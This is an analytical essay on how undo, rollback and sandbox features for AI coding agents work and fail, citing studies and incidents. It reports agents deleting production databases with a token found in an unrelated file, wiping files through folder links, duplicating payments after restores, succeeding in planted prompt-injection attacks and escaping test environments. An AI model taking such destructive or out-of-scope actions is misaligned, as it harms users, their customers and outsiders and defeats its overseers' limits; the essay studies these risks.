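On Replit, which hosts the apps its agent builds, a rollback restores the app's files, the agent's memory and the development database. Replit says that it "never touches your production database", which holds customers' data. That database has a separate recovery system, which by default can go back seven days. The owner can shorten this to six hours or turn it off. Restoring the production database doesn't change the code, so an owner who wants to return both to the same point in time has to restore each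 one and publish the app again.

The rules for what a rollback restores can change within months. In June 2026, a Replit rollback left even the development database unchanged unless the user chose to include it. By December, a rollback included it by default. Someone who had learned the June rule could now wipe test data they meant to keep. Replit's June guide also opened with "you never have to worry about losing your work", a promise that could make people feel safer than they are.

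Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* is more careful. It explains what each kind of undo in Visual Studio Code covers, and directs users to an outside service's own recovery tools for changes to things like deployments and databases. It also warns that the editor's list of pending edits leaves out changes made by terminal commands. A developer who reviews the agent's work from that list will therefore miss many of the changes that a checkpoint can't undo.

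### What stays exposed inside a sandbox

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that a sandboxed agent can still leak anything it can read if it has network access, and can still damage the project if it can write to the project folder. A coding agent usually needs both permissions because it has to download libraries and write code. Companies can reduce these risks without eliminating them. In the cloud version of Codex, for example, OpenAI downloads the libraries first, then removes stored passwords and keys and, by default, cuts off internet access before the agent starts work.

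Some sandboxes also cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits shell commands and any programs they start. According to Anthropic, the agent's file tools run outside it, and so do MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to services such as email or a database. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described default settings that restricted what commands could write much more than what they could read. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox isn't enough by itself for unattended work, and recommends putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider sandbox.

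In Claude Code, checkpoints and the built-in sandbox apply to different tools, and some mishaps fall outside both. If a shell command wrecks files inside the project folder, the sandbox permits it and the rewind doesn't reverse it. If the agent sends an email through an MCP server, neither feature helps. A developer with both switched on might feel doubly protected in cases that neither feature covers, though regular Git commits would cover the first one.

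### Five classes of reversibility

Users could keep track of all this more easily if the software identified which actions it could reverse. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action, each with a suggested rule for how freely the agent may act.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
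| R1 | The user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | A known further step makes up for the action at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can reverse the action or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission |

An action needs more than a saved copy to qualify as R1. For exact restoration, the system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

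A developer's private source file under version control can meet all three requirements. A file on a client's server fails the second if only the client's administrator can restore it. A web page that showed a wrong price for ten minutes fails the third, even if the developer restores the page exactly, because a customer may have seen the wrong price.

If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. The software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. It can also check the details of a request, since the same tool may either preview a change or make it. The software doesn't make backups, so a company can treat a file edit as R1 only if the company's own system confirms, before the edit, that it has saved a copy.

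Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0, mostly because the tools only read information. Of the other 203, they put 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Among tools that can change something, 57 percent can do something irreversible and only 15 percent are fully restorable.

The figures count tools, regardless of how often agents use them, and class each tool by the worst it ordinarily does, so they don't show that agents act irreversibly more than half the time. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million real actions, about 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible.

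### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with the help of AI, and their check of the labels was weak. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the original labels for 75 tools, were higher (harder to undo) for 67, and were lower for six. An AI system had proposed most of these ratings and he approved them in batches, so the review was not independent and does not measure the labels' accuracy.

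The 51 percent match rate also partly reflects the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool but only a small share of the R0 tools. If we weight each class by its size in the full list, the match rate is about 74 percent for all tools and roughly 60 percent for tools that can change something.

Of the 31 tools that the original list labeled R1, or restorable, Sufi kept only one in that class. He moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of these differences come from how strictly a reviewer reads the third requirement, for instance whether an automatic notification counts as an outsider seeing the change. But R1 is the class where the proposal would let an agent change things without asking first, and two people who helped design the system, working with AI, could not agree on which tools belong in it.

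The descriptions that come with the tools aren't a reliable substitute. MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the labels they had assigned for 118 of them. The hints can't express R2, the class for actions that can't be reversed but can be compensated for.

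### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works in practice. Suppose the system saves a copy of a two-paragraph price list, and the agent then garbles the first paragraph. A colleague later corrects a price in the second. When the developer notices the agent's mistake and restores the saved copy, the first paragraph is right again, but the colleague's correction is lost.

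The recovery would look perfect in a test that only compared the file with its 10:00 version. Waghmare and Sufi therefore measured both whether the agent's change was gone and whether later work had survived. They compared three methods on four small text files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
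| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

All four files gave the same result in every case. In a fourth scenario, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it held back the edit.

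A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the version the agent left and the current file. The saved copy and the agent's version differ only in the first paragraph, so the agent made that change. The agent's version and the current file differ only in the second paragraph, so the colleague made that one. The software can then undo the agent's change and keep the colleague's. If both changes are on the same line, the software can't separate them and leaves the decision to a person.

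GitHub's redesign of Copilot CLI moved from the first method to something like the second. Users no longer lose their own edits, but if they have edited a file since the agent made a mistake in it, they have to remove the mistake by hand.

These results also suggest that delegating more could make a checkpoint less useful. A developer who watches the agent will usually rewind before anyone has built on its mistake. If she has stopped watching, she may find the mistake days later. In the theory section's example, a checkpoint cut the loss from a repairable mishap from 100 to 5. Suppose that half of these mishaps are now found late, and that each of those causes a loss of 60. The average loss per repairable mishap becomes 32.5, and the expected loss per task rises from 2.1 to 2.65. Her total loss would then return to its level before checkpoints with 1.5 times as many tasks, rather than 1.9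 times. Nobody has measured this effect with real users.

### Undoing changes in Git and databases

The Git and database tests used six tools in 16 situations, with two versions of each. The usual way to undo a commit in Git is to move back one step in the project's history. This worked in an ordinary project, but if a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work wasn't lost, because the file was still on the disk.

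During a Git merge, the same undo restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was under way. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled the commit tool R1, and they take this result as a reason to add conditions to the label.

The database tests used SQLite, a small database program. If an agent creates a table by mistake, deleting it normally restores the database. But if someone has since added a row to the table, deleting the table destroys that row too, even though the database again matches its starting state exactly. Changes to existing data were harder to reverse because the tool made each change permanent before it reported back, so SQLite's rollback command had nothing left to cancel. Recovery worked if the system had saved the old values and nobody had changed the same row since.

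Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary work. They also made the edits one after another and did not test what happens if a colleague saves a change during the rollback. In a separate browser test, reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a richer editor. Because recovery depended on both the browser and the editor, no single label for "close tab" would be right in every case.

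### Asking for approval according to reversibility

If an agent asked for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, users might answer fewer prompts and pay more attention to each. Waghmare and Sufi tested a control of this kind on 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, one with attacks hidden in material the agent reads and one about customer service. They marked where in each recording their software would have stopped to ask. The agent in every run was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

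Attackers had planted instructions in 949 of the runs, and the attack succeeded in 47. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of these successes to a particular action. Their software would have required approval before all 29. A simpler rule, which requires approval before any action that changes data, would have required it before 18. In the 1,209 harmless runs, their software would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

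All 11 of the extra cases depend on how the software treats web browsing. Once an agent has read some data, a request to a website could disclose it, which can't be undone, so the software treats the request as R4 unless the address is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web browsing as ordinary reading instead, the software prompted before 18 of the 29 attack actions, the same number as the simpler rule. Classifying actions then saved only four prompts in harmless runs, with 1,891 compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

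That is disappointing if the hope was that reversibility would reduce approvals, but these benchmarks may contain few changes that a user could restore exactly. Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added text to it, so that the agent could proceed without asking. This removed one approval prompt from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs with planted attacks.

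The overall increase of nine prompts was uneven across types of task. Prompts rose from 34 to 47 in 21 harmless runs set in the workplace chat program Slack, but fell from 28 to 24 in 40 harmless runs of office work. Someone whose agent often reads the web and posts messages would notice the increase.

The replay had no users to answer the prompts, so it can't show how often people would have clicked "approve" and let an attack succeed. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. In Yan's study, people who decided every request refused about 60 percent of the requests that fell outside the task. The software would have stopped about four of the 29 attacks at the lower refusal rate and about 17 at the higher one. The simpler rule would have stopped about two and 11, respectively. Neither study used these attacks, so the true figures could fall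 outside these ranges.

The replay also doesn't show how much harm the software would prevent. A recorded run continues past the point where the software would have paused, but a real agent that got a refusal might give up, try another route or ask again. Waghmare and Sufi left out 18 successful attacks because they couldn't tell which action was responsible. And the attacks were benchmark exercises, so there were no real losses to prevent.

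A replay also holds people's behaviour fixed, so at best it could help estimate H₁ in the offset formula, the harm if nobody acts differently. It can't show whether users would give the agent more work or read its output less closely if they trusted the software to stop for anything serious.

### Why restoring an agent can repeat what it did

When an undo tool doesn't cover a mishap, the mishap usually just stays unfixed, but restoring an agent can also cause a new one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The system restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no memory of paying, so it pays Bob another $500.

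As a standard defence against this, banks and other services require each request to carry a unique reference and ignore any repeat of it. After a restore, an ordinary program that saved its reference sends the same one again. A language model writes the request again and may make up a new reference, in which case the bank processes two separate payments. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

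Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore approvals it has already used. If a manager gave the agent permission to do something once, the restored agent may still hold that permission and try to use it again. Zheng and colleagues found that a service rejects the second attempt if it keeps its own list of used approvals, but not if it only checks whether the approval is genuine.

Their experiment was small and used one model, but others have found related problems. Zheng and colleagues collected user reports of repeated actions or similar side effects from 12 agent products and frameworks (toolkits for building agents). Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, ran controlled tests on five frameworks without using a language model. CrewAI repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided repeating completed work after a pause for approval, but not after a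 crash. No two of the frameworks he compared behaved alike, so a developer who moves a payment workflow from one to another can't assume it will still pay only once.

An agent can repeat an action even if nobody restores anything. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 business tasks with simulated services. The models completed 83.5 percent of runs under normal conditions. The researchers then let the key action go through but withheld the confirmation, so the action looked to the agent like a failure. Of the runs the models could otherwise complete, they now got 46.7 percent right. When the agent simply tried again, it duplicated an outside action in 53 percent of trials.

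Sah and colleagues also tried references that the software calculates from the details of the task, so a second attempt gets the same reference. This eliminated duplicates on the three tasks where the service checked the references, but made no difference on services that ignored them. Such references should also help after a restore, provided the agent repeats exactly the same request.

In the theory section's example, a checkpoint left the rate of out-of-scope mishaps unchanged. If one rewind in 40 repeated an outside action, such as a payment, at a cost of 2,000, the expected loss per task would rise from 2.1 to 3.1, and the developer could delegate only 1.3 times as much before her total loss returned to its level before the checkpoint. Bhatia and Neuman propose leaving a mark on an agent's record after a rollback, which might make builders more careful about repeated actions but wouldn't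 stop a second payment.

To stop this, ACRFence proposes software that would log every irreversible action and keep the log where a restore can't erase it. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent asked to pay Bob the same $500 again, it would get back the original receipt and no money would move. If it asked to pay someone else instead, the software would block the request until a person confirmed that the change was deliberate. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested the software, and they accept that the second model could misjudge a request. It might do so if a customer really did owe Bob another $500.

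## Reports of mishaps outside the protected scope

Nobody lost real money or data in those tests, so evidence about real mishaps outside the protected scope has to come from people who describe their losses in public. Their accounts often describe step by step how the loss happened, but users whose undo button worked are missing because they had no loss to report.

### 290 public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, with 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. Of the 290, 205 came from GitHub pages where people report software problems. The rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US government's database of security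 flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (someone had demonstrated a way to attack), and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They first read 100 reports themselves and defined the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own on the first 100, so it is hard to judge how reliable the categories are.

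Of the incidents and exploits, 44 percent involved overwriting files, 39 percent deleting them, and 17 percent leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42 percent, the harm reached beyond the project folder, which the project's Git history doesn't cover. In an earlier version of the study by Zhong and colleagues, shell commands caused 65 percent of the damage. At that time, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot in Visual Studio Code could roll back only changes made with their built-in tools, and the command-line version of Codex had no rollback feature. Most of the reported damage therefore came from commands that these features didn't cover. We would expect some of this pattern in any collection of complaints, though, because a user who rewinds a bad edit has little reason to post about it.

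The researchers could tell how recovery went in 180 cases. Recovery was easy in 31 percent of them, for example with a single Git command. Another 29 percent took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. In the remaining 40 percent, the user permanently lost something.

These figures probably make recovery look much harder than it usually is. Suppose agents cause 2,000 mishaps, of which 1,900 are easy to fix and 100 are permanent. If people report one in 50 of the easy ones and one in four of the permanent ones, there will be 38 reports of easy cases and 25 of permanent ones. Permanent losses would make up about 40 percent of the reports but only 5 percent of the mishaps.

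In one report, an agent copied a user's iCloud documents and then removed the originals. The copies were empty placeholder files, and the user lost 110 legal documents.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes, and a report could have more than one. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval. The researchers attributed this to approval fatigue, since approving each action can mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. But they didn't record whether users had a backup or checkpoint, or were relying on one, so the study can't show how many were less careful because they felt protected.

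The 80 reports are 28 percent of the total, which doesn't show that skipping approvals is especially dangerous, because well over half of Claude Code users in the usage records had skipped approvals in some way. But the two figures cover different products and periods, and people who report a problem may not mention their settings.

In some reports, people gave up protection because it got in their way, which is almost the opposite of risk compensation. In 41 reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate tasks, such as running tests, or allowed harm within its limits. Some products offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox when it fails inside, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

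### A file system with undo built in

Zhong and colleagues built a possible remedy called YoloFS, a file system (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) for agents. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. This covers shell commands and files outside the project, which the checkpoints described earlier often miss. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

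To test YoloFS, the researchers prepared 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in ten. In the other, it took the program apart, saw what the program would do, and asked the user before running it. Codex's sandbox stopped all 11 commands, but Codex then asked for permission to run them outside the sandbox. The researchers didn't count this as a success, because the prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do.

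With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight projects. In one, a program meant to check the code's style had deleted two files, and the agent recognised that this was unusual. In the other three projects, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the job. One script, for example, copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

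No people took part in the tests, so we don't know whether users would have rejected the changes. Someone who trusts YoloFS might accept the final list without reading it. Even then, the number of damaged projects would fall from ten to three, and a developer would have to hand over about 3.3 times as many of these tasks to end up with as many damaged projects as before. However, the tasks were artificial, and each project had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier for the agent to spot.

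On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. With YoloFS, interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, which matched Codex. As with the sandboxes in the usage records, fewer interruptions give the agent more autonomy even if the user's attitude to risk stays the same.

YoloFS can't hold back an email or a request to another company's server. It would therefore have offered little protection against the best-known loss of 2026, in which an agent deleted a database through a hosting company's API, the interface that programs use to send instructions to the company's systems.

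### PocketOS and the backups that went with the data

PocketOS is a small company that sells car rental firms software for managing bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane, of what happened on 24 April 2026. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a login problem. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was stored on that volume.

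PocketOS had several safeguards. The agent was supposed to be working in staging, it had instructions not to run destructive commands, and Railway kept backups. But the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything, including deleting live data. The backups were on the same volume as the database, so one request deleted both. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

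Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately, according to a Railway post quoted by Tom's Hardware. A developer who had used the undo on the website could easily have assumed that it also covered the agent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, then spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Crane published his post before the recovery, so it overstates the permanent loss. The recovery came too late for the rental firms that had no record of which customers were arriving on Saturday. These firms had no say in how PocketOS used its agent.

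Crane overestimated his protection, but his account doesn't show that the safety nets led him to give the agent more autonomy, as risk compensation would require. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. He left the agent a way to reach live data because he wrongly believed the token was limited. He had made the token for another purpose, and he doesn't say that he supervised the agent less because he had backups or a staging environment.

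His account is also clearly slanted. He blames Cursor and Railway, had contacted lawyers, and had good reason to stress what the two companies had promised. The basic event isn't in dispute, since *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, reproduces the same deletion command.

The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the facts, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action.

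### A live database mistaken for a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

The agent used Prisma, a database toolkit, to compare two versions of the database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database that it wipes and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, including those for users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old instructions that Prisma used for the rebuild didn't include them.

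The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other places where it still existed, but had to rebuild the site and put the content back. Antipov doesn't report whether the backups were the reason for giving the agent so much freedom. The site wasn't critical, and that alone may have been the reason.

Before the July loss, Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* had announced a check that stops AI agents from running Prisma's database reset command without the user's explicit permission. The loss came through a different command, whose name suggests it only compares things. We don't know which version the developer had, but someone who had read the announcement could reasonably have felt safe from an accidental reset.

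In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents, and that people ought to be able to delegate a database safely. He mentions three similar cases. In July 2025, an agent on Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. A freeze is only an instruction unless the system also blocks changes. In the second case, an agent responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables. In the third, an agent deleted a cloud database along with its snapshots, much as happened at PocketOS.

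Prisma says version 8 of its software has no reset command and no shadow database. That would prevent data from being lost the way this developer lost it, which is stronger protection than asking for permission. But an agent could still delete a database by other means, and Prisma has a commercial interest in persuading people that they can now delegate more.

### 48,000 files behind folder links

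In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files. The post is no longer available, and the press accounts all appear to depend on it, so this is one person's claim. Fadilpašić (2026) covered the claim for TechRadar in *'I broke something'*, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) summarizes that coverage in detail.

As a precaution, the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment called the "mirror", which contained 614 folder links. On Windows, such a link looks like an ordinary folder but leads to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's working files.

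When the agent cleared the mirror, it followed the links and deleted the files they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, only some 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written.

The deletion also damaged the Git repository, which was the second safeguard. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable and that people on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup. A copy of the repository on another machine would have survived.

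Here the safety net did affect what the agent was allowed to do, because clearing out a folder is a normal step when the folder is only a copy. Test environments are meant to allow such steps, and this doesn't mean the developer had become careless. But the links made an action that seemed safe in the copy as dangerous as it would have been in the original. He would not have learned this from ten successful jobs. YoloFS would have held such deletions for review, but it runs only on Linux.

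Agents have reportedly caused similar damage while doing safety work. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes a loss that happened during a test of the protection meant to prevent it.

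### The television series

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a few weeks before its premiere. According to Gil's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (2026), the claim came from unnamed sources, who said the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claim that an AI agent was responsible as disputed.

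*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could put the season together again, but *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the premiere moved to 2027.

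TV4's explanation is better supported than the original claim because it follows an investigation and comes from a named programme director. The case therefore shouldn't count as a mishap caused by an agent, though a list of incidents compiled from that week's headlines could easily have included it. It still shows that a backup can fail to restore something well within its intended scope, whoever deleted the original.

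### Whether the safety nets changed what people allowed

The table compares the cases on the points that matter for risk compensation.

| Case | Safety net | Evidence that it led to more autonomy | Did it cover the loss? | What people recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Staging, instructions to the agent, backups | A mistaken belief about a token left live data within reach | No | An old copy at first, the data two days later |
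| Website database | Backups | None reported | Mostly | Most of the content, after a rebuild |
| 48,000 files (one developer's claim) | Test copy, local Git history | The copy made deletion acceptable | No | Git history unrecoverable |
| Television series | Backup | No agent involved, according to TV4 | It should have, but it failed | The raw footage, but not the edit |

None of these people says that they supervised an agent less because they could undo its mistakes, but this is only weak evidence against risk compensation. Someone who has just lost a database may not have noticed that they had stopped paying attention, and has little reason to volunteer it if they did. Crane, for example, wanted to show that he had followed the vendors' advice.

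We also don't know what they would have done without protection. Without a staging environment, Crane might not have given the agent the task, in which case having one indirectly led to the loss. Or he might have used the agent on the live system and lost the data sooner. Closer supervision might not have helped, since the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Some jobs, such as renumbering pages, would seem too harmless to supervise with or without protection. A law professor lost an entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes when an agent was given that job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

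We can't estimate how common such losses are from these reports, because we don't know how many agent sessions there were or what share of mishaps people report. A rise in reports could simply mean that more people use agents or that newspapers have become more interested in them.

The reports do show how a safety net can fail when someone needs it. At PocketOS and in the case of the 48,000 files, the same action destroyed both the data and the copy meant to protect it. If a backup on a separate system fails one time in 20, a developer whose live database disappears will lose everything in one such accident out of 20. If the backup is on the same volume as the database and the agent deletes that volume, she will lose everything every time. She has then counted as repairable a loss that belongs in the out-of-scope term of the earlier loss formula, so even a modest increase in delegation could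 leave her worse off.

### Agents that got out of test environments

AI companies also use closed environments to test what new models can do. These environments are supposed to protect outsiders, but in 2026 several companies discovered that agents had affected outside systems. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were each still investigating how their agents had compromised third-party systems during testing.

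It would be risk compensation by an organisation if a company had lowered its other safeguards because it thought the environment was closed, for instance by deciding that nobody needed to watch the test as it ran. Axios doesn't report whether any of the companies did this. Security specialists told Axios they were surprised that the companies lacked the controls to see the escapes in real time. The companies may have left out such controls because they trusted the environment too much, or they may never have developed them for any kind of test.

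A company testing a model's hacking skill may have to remove some restrictions however safe it feels, because the test doesn't work if the model refuses to hack. Proof that the company lowered a safeguard therefore wouldn't be enough to show risk compensation. The clearest sign would be that it dropped a safeguard it could have kept during the test, and would have kept if it had thought the agent could reach the outside world.

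Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that his team had seen similar escapes in 2019. In one, a prototype agent on a co-founder's home network got out through a badly configured firewall and began scanning other systems. Antani and Evan Peña, of the security startup Armadin, recommend treating agents like insiders who might do harm, by limiting their permissions and logging everything they do on a network. This is more cautious than Anthropic's advice that a tight perimeter lets people relax oversight. Anthropic's advice depends on knowing that the perimeter is tight.
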